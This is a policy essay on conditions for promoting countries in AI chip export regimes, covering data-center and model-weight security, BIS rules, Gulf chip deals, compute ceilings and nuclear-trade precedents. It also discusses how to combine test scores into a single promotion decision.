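An exporter can learn a good deal about the security of chips and model weights by inspecting a data center, but rather little about the security of know-how. Stealing 1,000 chips takes a truck and leaves empty racks that an inspector can count. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Customers' work includes their data, their code and their methods for training models, and much of that knowledge never sits in a data center. RAND, an American research institute, points out in a study of "algorithmic insights" (the techniques and know-how behind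 AI progress) that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than weights.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether a data center is secure depends on who is trying to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a site at each level could probably stop. It also gives a rough team, schedule and budget for each kind of attacker.

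| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang, or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

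Ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, a second login factor and encrypted storage, covers most of the first two levels. At level 3 the operator has to guard against its own staff, who already have passwords. It keeps fewer copies of the weights, gives fewer people access to them, screens those people, and restricts the interfaces to the model. An operator facing a state agency should assume that the attacker will get into the network anyway. One defense is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory even while a chip is working on it. Level 5 calls for completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave the site, and specially designed hardware.

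Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report that identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which attackers could carry out each. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An attacker needs only one of the 38 methods to work, so an auditor who averages scores across categories could pass a site with excellent encryption and an unlocked loading dock.

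Level 5 is still a goal. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out only in May 2026, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States. An exporter that required level 5 from Malaysia today would in effect be refusing to promote it.

### The conditions BIS set for companies

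The most detailed official list of security conditions for AI data centers came with BIS's January 2025 rule. The conditions applied to validated end users, the companies approved in advance. BIS gave them until January 2026 to meet the main cybersecurity and staffing conditions, but abandoned enforcement before then.

For physical security, BIS banned windows in server rooms and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response.

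The cybersecurity baseline was FedRAMP High, the strictest standard in the US government's program for approving cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. BIS added rules for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Operators had to store them on machines that no other organization used and cap how fast data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, thoroughly reviewed set of functions.

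A terabyte of weights would leak in six months (about 15.8 million seconds) at roughly 63 kilobytes per second. Almost any ordinary network connection is faster, so the condition applied to nearly every route into a machine holding the weights.

BIS told operators to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or for a company on a US blacklist. People who had worked for other companies from those places needed extra vetting. A rule based on work history is better than one based on nationality, but this rule would still have denied unescorted access to every former Huawei engineer, and Southeast Asia has many of them.

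Operators had to stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment made by companies from embargoed countries. They also had to plan secure shipment of their own chips and dispose of old ones verifiably. Twice a year, they had to send BIS a count of the chips at every site, including any lost, broken, moved or resold.

Nearly all of these duties fell on the company. BIS formally required something of the host government only when a company applied to be a "national" validated end user, because the company's government then needed an arrangement with the United States. If either side canceled the arrangement, the company could lose its status. In practice, though, a company can't meet several of the conditions without its government's help.

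| Condition | What the company can do | What only the host government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Build walls, hire guards | Send police when the alarm sounds |
| Annual audit | Pay the assessor, fix the faults | Admit foreign assessors and let them report abroad |
| Staff vetting | Check references and sanctions lists | Open criminal records; make the checks lawful |
| Reporting | Count chips and disclose losses | Lift secrecy rules that forbid disclosure |
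| Protection from seizure | Write procedures | Limit its own powers |

In November 2026, BIS removed its export-control category for model weights along with most of the January 2025 rule, as Morrison Foerster notes. A promotion regime meant to protect weights now has to do so through the conditions it puts on chips.

### Microsoft and G42

One arrangement of this kind exists between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the two signed what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the agreement is between the two companies, which developed it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft described it as governing their work on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Microsoft's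 cloud.

TechRound, a business news site, lists conditions on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and know-your-customer checks, and reports that Microsoft built a compliance system to handle them. These public accounts give the subjects of the agreement but omit its standards, including which attackers the sites must withstand, who audits them, and what happens if Emirati officials want to enter one. Another government that wanted to copy the agreement would have to guess at these details.

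The agreement also covers only one partnership. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that G42 wants to build 10 to 100 times more data-center capacity than its Microsoft agreement outlined, on its own or with other partners. Good security at Microsoft's sites would be weak evidence that these other data centers are secure. CSIS also found that Emirati officials accept the security reasons for American controls but are frustrated with how Washington applies them. With published standards, they would at least know what to build.

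### A test for the whole country

A country-level test should start with the share of computing power at large sites that have passed an audit. Counting sites instead would be misleading. Suppose a country has 20 large data centers, two of which hold 80 percent of the computing power. If the other 18 pass, the government can report that 90 percent of its sites are secure, although those sites hold only 20 percent of the computing power.

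The audit must measure a data center's security against a named level, because "international best practice" is too vague to test. "Level 3", for example, means that ten competent criminals with $1 million and a few months would probably fail to breach the security, as would a dishonest technician. Auditors can test this by hiring people to try, with the operator's permission.

BIS wanted assessors who were accredited by the FedRAMP office and had already certified a cloud provider at the High level. Those credentials are decent evidence of competence but weaker evidence of independence, because a data center that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A national supervisor should assign the auditor, charge the operator a fixed fee and change the auditor about every three years. Few firms in a country like Malaysia would have the experience BIS asked for, so a local firm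 could work alongside a foreign one for the first few audits.

The candidate state also needs a vetting law that lets operators check the criminal records and past employers of anyone with unescorted access, and gives rejected applicants a way to appeal. An assessor can ask to see a sample of completed checks with the names removed. If operators vetted 2,000 people last year and rejected none, the assessor should ask why.

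BIS allowed 30 days to disclose the theft or loss of chips in transit. That may be fast enough for chips, but it is far too slow for model weights. A better rule would give operators 24 hours to notify the national authority of a suspected weight theft, and give the authority another 24 hours to tell the exporting government and the model's owner. The exporting government could then compare these notices with break-ins that its own agencies discover. As with missing chips, a country should be penalized less for a theft it reported than for one it concealed.

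### When the host government wants to get in

BIS required operators to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". A company can write such procedures, but if the host government tries to seize the chips, the company's guards can't lawfully keep out police with a warrant and are unlikely to try to keep out soldiers.

The law should not ban entry outright, because in other cases an exporter wants the police to go in, as Indonesian officials did when they raided Megaspeed's office. It should instead set different rules for counting chips and for using them. With an ordinary court order, officers could enter, read serial numbers and take away records. To take control of the machines or copy weights and customer data, they would need a second order from a senior court. The exporter and the owner would have to be notified, and the owner given a chance to object first.

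An assessor should read the country's emergency-powers law as carefully as its data-center law, because a minister who can suspend court orders by decree can suspend the ones that protect data centers. The assessor should also check what the government did in its last crisis, including whether it took over a telephone network or a foreign-owned mine and, if so, whether it compensated the owner.

Governments can break their own laws, so operators need technical protection too. If a site encrypts its stored weights and the owner keeps the keys abroad, soldiers who seize the building probably can't read the weights, provided they are not in use at the time. But the soldiers still get the chips, and a state with competent engineers could wipe the machines and train its own model on them. Court orders and encryption can't prevent this, so the exporter has to send no more chips than it is willing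 to have seized.

A host government may fairly object that the United States keeps powers it is asking others to give up, because American courts can order American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. An exporter that wants limits on entry could agree to send its own demands for data stored in the host country through that country's courts.

### Why a pass must expire

A site's defenses can stay the same while its attackers get better. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

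Less than eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). This network had stronger defenses, and its builders had not deliberately included a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

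These results don't show that the same attack would succeed against a certified data center. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-run data center has staff watching at all hours, and they would have 15 hours to notice such an attack. All 12 runs also targeted the same network, so they are weaker evidence about other networks.

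Even so, the low cost of a run should worry anyone relying on an old certificate. RAND's level 1 attacker has $1,000, enough for nearly six runs at the median price. The public version of the model has safeguards against this use, but a criminal who obtained an unprotected model of similar ability would be much more dangerous than an amateur with the same budget was in 2024. Nevo expected AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. Because RAND defined its levels by the attackers a site can stop, a site can drop from level 3 to level 2 even if nothing at the site changes.

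Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew a similar conclusion for companies. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article by the security vendor fromIT.

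The annual audit that BIS required is therefore a minimum. A site that passed in April 2026 would still have had four months left on its certificate when the institute published its December result. When a recognized government tester reports a jump of this size, the regime should also require every large site to repeat the affected part of the audit within 90 days. Auditors should use the strongest models available for these tests. At a few hundred dollars per run, the models would be a small part of the audit's cost.

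### Cost and the size of the site

Smaller operators will object, with reason, that all this favors the big American cloud companies. Those companies already hold FedRAMP certificates because they sell to the US government, and they can spread the cost of guards, auditors and security engineers over far more chips.

Suppose security at the required level costs $3 million a year. A site that rents out 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour takes in about $17.5 million if it is always full, so security would take 17 percent of its revenue. A site with 50,000 takes in $876 million on the same terms, so even five times the security spending would be under 2 percent of its revenue. If every site had to meet the same requirements, many local operators would close or sell to a larger company, and the host government might reasonably doubt that promotion had benefited it.

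Stricter requirements for larger sites answer much of this objection. Larger sites need more protection against chip theft, since losing 50,000 H100s is much worse than losing 500. But model weights need the same protection at any site, because a terabyte file of weights is as valuable on one server in a university basement as in the largest data center in the country. The required level of security should therefore depend on both the size of the site and the value of the weights stored there.

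| Site | Chips only, or published models | Unpublished weights of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,700 H100s | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| 1,700 to 25,000 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Over 25,000 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

The lowest band ends at the small-order limit from the January 2025 rule, while the 25,000 figure is a judgment that an exporter could change. A small operator can stay at level 2 by declining to store other companies' secret weights, which few companies would ask it to store. The supervisor should count linked sites as one, because otherwise a company could stay in the lowest band by building fifteen data centers of 1,600 chips each. Level 4 will be hard for almost any operator to reach, so new sites should open in stages and receive more chips as they pass each level.

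American companies would keep some advantage under this scheme because they have more experience and can hire better people. The exporter can avoid adding to that advantage by accepting any competent audit that tests against the same attacker, even if the paperwork doesn't follow an American standard.

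## When a trusted country becomes powerful

Every test described so far measures a country's conduct while its government has few chips and wants more. An exporter that runs them all can learn that the country's chips are in their racks, that its cloud providers turn away barred customers, and that its data centers would probably stop a criminal gang. After promotion, the country has more chips and perhaps less need of the exporter. If its government then breaks its word, it will have far more compute than it had when it was inspected.

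Defection, meaning a breach on that scale, could involve seizing American-owned servers, lending them to a rival's army, or training weapons models that the government had promised not to train. Testing a country's conduct makes the exporter less likely to promote a future defector, but it doesn't limit the damage if the exporter misjudges a country, and promotion increases that damage.

### A worked illustration

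This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. Let C be the exporter's benefit from promoting a country, including sales, goodwill and influence. The benefit is proportional to the compute sent, so C also represents the size of the promotion. If the country defects, the exporter loses C²/10. If p is the exporter's confidence that the country will behave, the exporter's expected gain is C − (1 − p) × C²/10, which is positive only if p is greater than 1 − 10/C.

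| Size of promotion (C) | Loss if the country defects | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 250 | 80% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 95% |

A promotion of 20 breaks even at 50 percent confidence, while a promotion of 100 requires 90 percent. The break-even point is a poor target because the added risk cancels the whole benefit. An exporter that is 90 percent confident gains 25 on average from a promotion of 50 but nothing from a promotion of 100.

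The result depends on the loss growing with the square of C. If the loss were five times C, the exporter would need 80 percent confidence at every size and would have no reason to treat a powerful country differently from a weak one. People who disagree about capability ceilings may be disagreeing about how steeply the loss rises. One reason to expect a steep rise is that a small stock of chips can run a chatbot service, but only a large one can train a model that rivals the exporter's best. However, some misuse, such as running many copies of a hacking model, probably grows roughly in line with the number of chips. The loss may also level off at the top, since a country that can already train one frontier model may not become much more dangerous with another 100,000 chips.

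### Why a sincere promise may not hold

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of the underlying problem. War is wasteful, so two states should both prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. They may fight anyway if one of them is growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to demand better terms once it is stronger, but nobody could then hold it to that promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now.

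Fearon applied the same reasoning to concessions that themselves shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give up some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted to defend Leningrad, because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the declining side would lose more by waiting than both sides together would save by avoiding a fight. If the shift is slow enough, they can keep adjusting the terms.

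AI chips are the kind of concession Fearon described, because they make the recipient stronger the next time the two governments negotiate. Here the danger is a refused sale rather than war. The exporter may withhold chips even from an honest government, and both lose the trade. More inspections won't help much, because the exporter is unsure what the recipient's government, or its successor, will want to do once it is stronger, and the officials promising restraint today may not know either.

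Confidence can therefore also fall as a promotion grows. In the illustration, an exporter that stayed 99 percent confident at every size could promote up to C = 1,000 before the expected gain disappeared. But a stronger government has more to gain from defecting and less to fear, so the exporter's confidence might instead drop by one percentage point for every 10 units. The expected gain would then disappear at about C = 95.

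The recipient also has a commitment problem, because it may spend billions on buildings and power lines that will be useless if a later American administration stops chip exports. A government worried about this has good reason to stockpile chips or keep a Chinese supplier in reserve, and either would look suspicious to the exporter.

### Whether capability should count

*Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion*, published by the think tank CNAS in April 2025, recommended keeping "cap-like restrictions" on countries able to leapfrog the American lead, and named the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Small quantities of compute would stay easy to get. CNAS selected the two countries for what they could build. That is a reasonable basis for a limit if the exporter is worried about losing its lead, because a country's good conduct doesn't reduce that risk.

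One objection to a ceiling is that it is unfair, because two governments could enforce the same laws equally well and only the rich one would reach it. A ceiling also weakens the incentive to reform. A government that has reached it gains nothing from further reform, and one that expects to reach it soon may not bother to start. The industry also argues that buyers who can't get enough American chips will buy Chinese ones.

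The unfairness is smaller if the exporter publishes one ceiling for every promoted country instead of singling out two. The ceiling would constrain only countries with the money and electricity to reach it, but they would know the rule before they built data centers. The exporter can preserve much of the incentive for good conduct by raising the ceiling each year only for countries that still pass the tests. It can also keep offering other rewards, such as faster decisions.

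Chinese chips are a harder problem, because a country that has reached its ceiling on American chips could add Chinese ones that American inspectors never see. As a condition of supplying its own chips, the exporter could count all advanced chips in the country toward the ceiling, whatever their origin. That works only while the country wants American chips more than it wants to escape the limit, which is probably the case for now. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took hundreds of thousands of American chips into China in 2025, which suggests that China had few good ones to spare. This could change within a few years, so the ceiling should be generous enough that leaving the regime looks worse than staying.

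A country's capability should therefore affect its ceiling but not its test scores. For example, its customs service shouldn't get a worse mark because the country can afford a large data center.

### Setting a ceiling behind the frontier

In its January 2025 rule, BIS gave each national validated end user an allocation that started at 633 million TPP per country (about 40,000 H100s) and roughly doubled every year, reaching 5,064 million by the end of 2027. BIS aimed to keep these companies about 12 months behind the frontier.

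Unlike a fixed limit, a moving one lets the host country keep growing, and companies can plan around its published schedule. But keeping the country a set time behind protects only the exporter's lead. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, leading models became far more capable within eight months. A country kept 12 months behind would still get those stronger models a year later. If the exporter fears what a model can do, rather than who has it first, the lag only gives the exporter time to prepare.

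A ceiling fixed at a number of chips has a different flaw, because developers keep learning to do more with the same chips. Some evidence of how quickly they improve comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of its models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model has at each step, so lower is better.

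OpenAI gave figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, excluding OpenAI's internal model. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

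A country under a chip ceiling could not achieve all of that improvement. OpenAI's models improve both when it uses more chips and when it uses them better, and the chart combines the two effects. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump mostly reflects OpenAI fixing its pretraining after two years of failing to scale it up. On this reading, the company applied two years of ordinary research at once and then moved to larger runs. This is plausible, and if true, the new slope would be a bad guide to the next few years. A country under the ceiling could still copy the research, but not the larger runs.

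The chart also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage, so gains from it would add to what the chart shows.

Estimates of efficiency alone are more useful for setting a ceiling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues. They imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, based on the models that reach each level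 of capability with the least training compute. Each row below starts with a ceiling of 50,000 H100s and shows how many H100s today's methods would need to match what those 50,000 could do later.

| Rate of efficiency gain | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months | 141,000 | 1.1 million |
| Halving every 6 months | 200,000 | 3.2 million |
| 16 times a year | 800,000 | 205 million |

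The bottom right figure is hard to believe because it assumes that a very fast rate continues for three years, but the top row is enough to cause a problem. To keep a country from exceeding what 50,000 H100s can do today at any point in the next three years, the exporter would have to set the ceiling at about 2,200 H100s. That is close to the small-order exception for a single buyer in the January 2025 rule, and too little to persuade any government to reform its customs service.

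These gains reach a capped country only if its engineers learn the new methods, but much of this knowledge spreads through papers and people who change jobs. An exporter should therefore decide which harm its ceiling is meant to prevent. If the exporter wants to protect its lead, it can set the ceiling as a share of its own compute, so that the ceiling rises as its compute grows. If it is worried about a particular dangerous capability, a limit on the number of chips will eventually fail, and the exporter will need some control over how the country uses them.

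### Other ways to limit the risk

A regime could demand more proof as the volume of exports grows. More random checks help rule out diversion, since 300 clean checks put the share of chips missing below about 1 percent, and 3,000 put it below 0.1 percent. Extra checks are much less useful against defection, because they can't be used to predict what the government will want in five years. At high volumes, the exporter should ask for different evidence, such as a long record of respecting foreign property during crises, or a government that has obeyed court rulings against its security services.

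Foreign ownership goes further, because when an American company owns and runs the servers, the host government can't direct their use without openly taking them over. The government may benefit less from the chips as a result, which is why some governments resist the condition. The protection is weaker if the American company is only a tenant, because the local owner keeps the hardware when the lease ends. It is also weaker if the company owns the servers but local staff run them, because those staff have the access that a hostile government would need. Even if the company both owns and runs the servers, the government could still seize them by force.

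Staged delivery follows most directly from Powell's argument, since it turns a large, sudden shift in power into a series of small ones. An exporter that has agreed to supply 100,000 chips could send 10,000 at a time and release each batch only after inspectors had accounted for the last. But after nine batches the country has 90,000 chips and the exporter has only 10,000 left to withhold, so a patient government could comply until then and break the terms afterward. Wear and obsolescence restore some of the exporter's leverage. If servers last five years, a country with 100,000 chips has to replace 20,000 a year to maintain its stock. The agreement should cover those replacements too, so that the exporter always has future deliveries to withhold.

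A country could also renounce a sensitive capability while keeping everything else. For AI, it might promise not to train models above a certain size. That promise would be hard to verify, because the same chips can train a model at night and serve customers during the day. The exporter could make large-scale pretraining harder by supplying clusters with slow connections between servers, which are still adequate for running most models. Slow connections would hinder reinforcement learning less, because the chips spend much of their time running the model, so this barrier is likely to weaken.

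Of these options, a rising ceiling combined with staged delivery seems the best starting point, because neither depends on guessing a foreign government's future intentions. Foreign ownership is a useful addition for volumes above the ceiling, because it lets the host country have a large data center industry without giving its government the same amount of compute.

### The Gulf agreements

With the two countries CNAS named, the United States has mostly relied instead on ownership, investment and case-by-case approval, and has set no public ceiling on either country.

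During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its core is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American partners (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

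Approvals came more slowly. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company. In 8-bit arithmetic performance, 35,000 GB300s equal roughly 88,000 H100s, well above the 50,000 that the January 2025 rule allotted to an ordinary middle-group country for three years. Commerce said the approvals depended on rigorous security and reporting requirements, but that description gives another government little idea of what it would have to do.

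Fewer chips have arrived than the announcements suggest. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE and had licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together these are equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. The partners in Stargate UAE planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

The UAE's promotion in July 2026 removed the license requirement for approved recipients, and BIS set no quantity limit in the rule. The recipients include the UAE's Ministry of Defense and armed forces (Federal Register). This is almost the opposite of what CNAS had recommended 15 months earlier. If a company misuses its chips, its government could step in, but the armed forces are part of the government whose future intentions are in doubt.

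BIS attached an unusual ownership condition to the Emirati companies. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approved status. The deadline is useful because it gives Washington a date on which it can reconsider. Whether the condition reduces the risk depends on what "become U.S. companies" means in practice. Moving a headquarters to Delaware would bring the parent company under American courts, but the servers and most of the people who run them would still be in Abu Dhabi.

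Events also influenced the timing of the promotion. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connected it with the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. That role makes the UAE a valuable partner now, but it is a weak reason to trust the country for the life of a data center, because the strategy could change sooner.

Saudi Arabia is on stricter terms. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored license requirements for the country group that includes it, so American officials can still stop or slow each large order, or have it delivered in stages. But Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each were no better than an H100, that would be nearly twice the most that a national validated company could have held in one country under the January 2025 rule.

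Its firm plans are smaller. In October 2026 Humain announced a program with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. Of this, 50 megawatts is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An American tenant gives some assurance about who is using three-fifths of the site today, but that assurance would end if the tenant left and Humain remained.

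The figures for Humain's program work out to about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt would power roughly 320,000 chips, and the Emirati campus's full 5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.6 million.

Qatar, which CNAS had not named, received the largest of these approvals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) covers exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI). Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the approval is for 300,000 advanced chips, of which up to 200,000, or two-thirds, will go to data centers in Qatar that American companies own. The other 100,000 or more would be at least twice an ordinary country's entire allocation under the old rule.

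The Gulf governments also have reasons to doubt American promises. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 amid a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, and later returned. Hancock reports that the more immediate concern in the Gulf was that the upheaval could make Washington reluctant to approve further exports. A public promotion schedule that states the grounds for slowing it would protect these governments better than a personal relationship with the head of a chip company.

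### What nuclear trade shows

Governments have long dealt with a similar problem in nuclear trade. A civilian program trains engineers and can produce material for a bomb, and the supplier can't take the training back. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common conditions for nuclear exports.

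The hardest case is technology for enriching uranium, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. For decades the group asked its members only to exercise "restraint" in selling it. In June 2011, after about seven years of argument, the members agreed on criteria. The recipient must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, accept full international inspections, including those under a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, and run its own export controls. It must also promise the supplier's government not to use the technology for explosives or pass it on without consent. Argentina and Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the group allowed them to use their regional inspection arrangement instead.

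Those are tests of conduct and commitment, and a designer of chip criteria could copy their form. But the group also limits what even a fully qualified country can do with the technology. Under its guidelines, suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, sharing the know-how to design and build the plant, so that the recipient operates a "black box" it can't easily copy. The recipient also has to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent; weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The nearest equivalent for AI is an American-run cluster that rents computing time to local customers.

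The UAE accepted a stricter limit. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel on its territory. The United States can end cooperation if the UAE breaks that commitment. The UAE has since built four large reactors, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024, and buys its fuel abroad. It also won the right to reopen the terms if the United States gave a neighbor a better deal, which matters because Saudi Arabia has long resisted making the same promise. A chip agreement with a ceiling could include such a clause, because without one the first country to accept strict terms may look foolish when the next one gets easier terms.

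The UAE's renunciation of uranium enrichment is an encouraging precedent, but it transfers badly to chips. An enrichment plant is a separate facility that inspectors can recognize, and the UAE never had one to give up. A country that has reactors but doesn't enrich uranium still needs regular fuel deliveries, so its supplier keeps its leverage. A chip keeps working without further deliveries, so the exporter has to wait until it wears out to regain leverage, and the owner can use it for training in the meantime.

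Civilian nuclear help is also associated with weapons programs. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. In a simple comparison, countries with at least one agreement were about 500 percent more likely to begin a weapons program than countries with none. Around 80 percent of the countries that began programs did so after receiving civilian help. The four exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was available. Fuhrmann found the link strongest for countries facing military threats. If the same holds for AI, the exporter should worry most about a well-behaved partner that faces such threats.

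The 500 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because weapons programs are rare and most countries that received help never started one. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian help. Fuhrmann's statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) emphasizes sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or bomb design, which supports restricting the most dangerous items instead of the whole trade. That is harder to do with chips, because the same product often has both ordinary and sensitive uses.

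Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) accepts that energy programs give a country more technical ability to build a bomb, but finds that they also make a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, because the country's reactors depend on foreign supply. Promotion could likewise give a country both more capability and more reason to comply. A Gulf state with 300,000 American chips has more computing power to misuse, but also much more to lose from a cutoff if it can't get replacements from China.

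## Setting the bar and combining the tests

After running all four tests, an exporter has to turn the results into a single decision. The same results can lead to promotion under one rule and rejection under another, so the exporter should choose the rule before it sees the results.

Take three invented countries, each marked out of 10 on export-control enforcement, diversion record, cloud providers' customer checks and data-center security.

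| Country | Enforcement | Diversion | Cloud checks | Security | Total | 25 points overall | At least 5 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 21 | Fails | Fails |
| B | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 26 | Passes | Fails |
| B, corrected | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 28 | Passes | Passes |
| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 31 | Passes | Passes |

The corrected row allows for how hard B's police look for smuggling, since a country that searches more will find more.

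### Adding up points

A points total rewards improvement on any test, which suits a government that wants to show quick progress. It also evens out mistakes, because an assessor who is too harsh on one test may be too lenient on another.

But strength on one test doesn't make up for weakness on another. B's 7 for security won't stop anyone from trucking servers out of the country. A country with marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0 would pass with no data-center security.

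Governments will also seek points where they are easiest to get. A is four points short of the pass mark. It could train investigators and speed up its courts, which would take years, or it could pay contractors to raise its security mark from 4 to 8. The second option would bring its total to the pass mark of 25 but leave its enforcement mark at 4.

The Peddling Peril Index, the public ranking of export controls, adds together points for categories such as legislation and enforcement. China's 197 out of 200 for legislation helps bring its total to 579, only 21 points behind Indonesia, although Indonesia scores nearly three times as much for enforcement.

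Weights don't fix this, and they give whoever sets them a good deal of power. If one test counts double and the pass mark rises in proportion, to 31.25 out of 50, B fails with 30 when that test is diversion but passes with 34 when it is enforcement. Officials who already know B's marks could pick the weighting that gives the result they want.

### A minimum on every test

Minimums make a government work on its weakest areas. State A would have to improve both its enforcement and its security, and improvements in other areas would not help it gain promotion.

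This suits the harms better, because diversion, remote access and theft are separate ways to lose control of computing power. But raising a mark from 4 to 5 can now be worth billions of dollars, and raising it from there to 9 is worth nothing. Candidates will do just enough to pass each test, and their ambassadors will argue about the borderline marks. Correcting B's mark from 4 to 6 is legitimate, but to outsiders it would look exactly like a favor. The exporter therefore has to publish the formula for such corrections before marking any candidate.

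Requiring a minimum score on every test also means that some deserving countries will fail through bad luck. If a deserving country has a 90 percent chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 66 percent chance of passing all four. With eight tests, the chance falls to 43 percent. An exporter should therefore be slow to add tests, even sensible ones.

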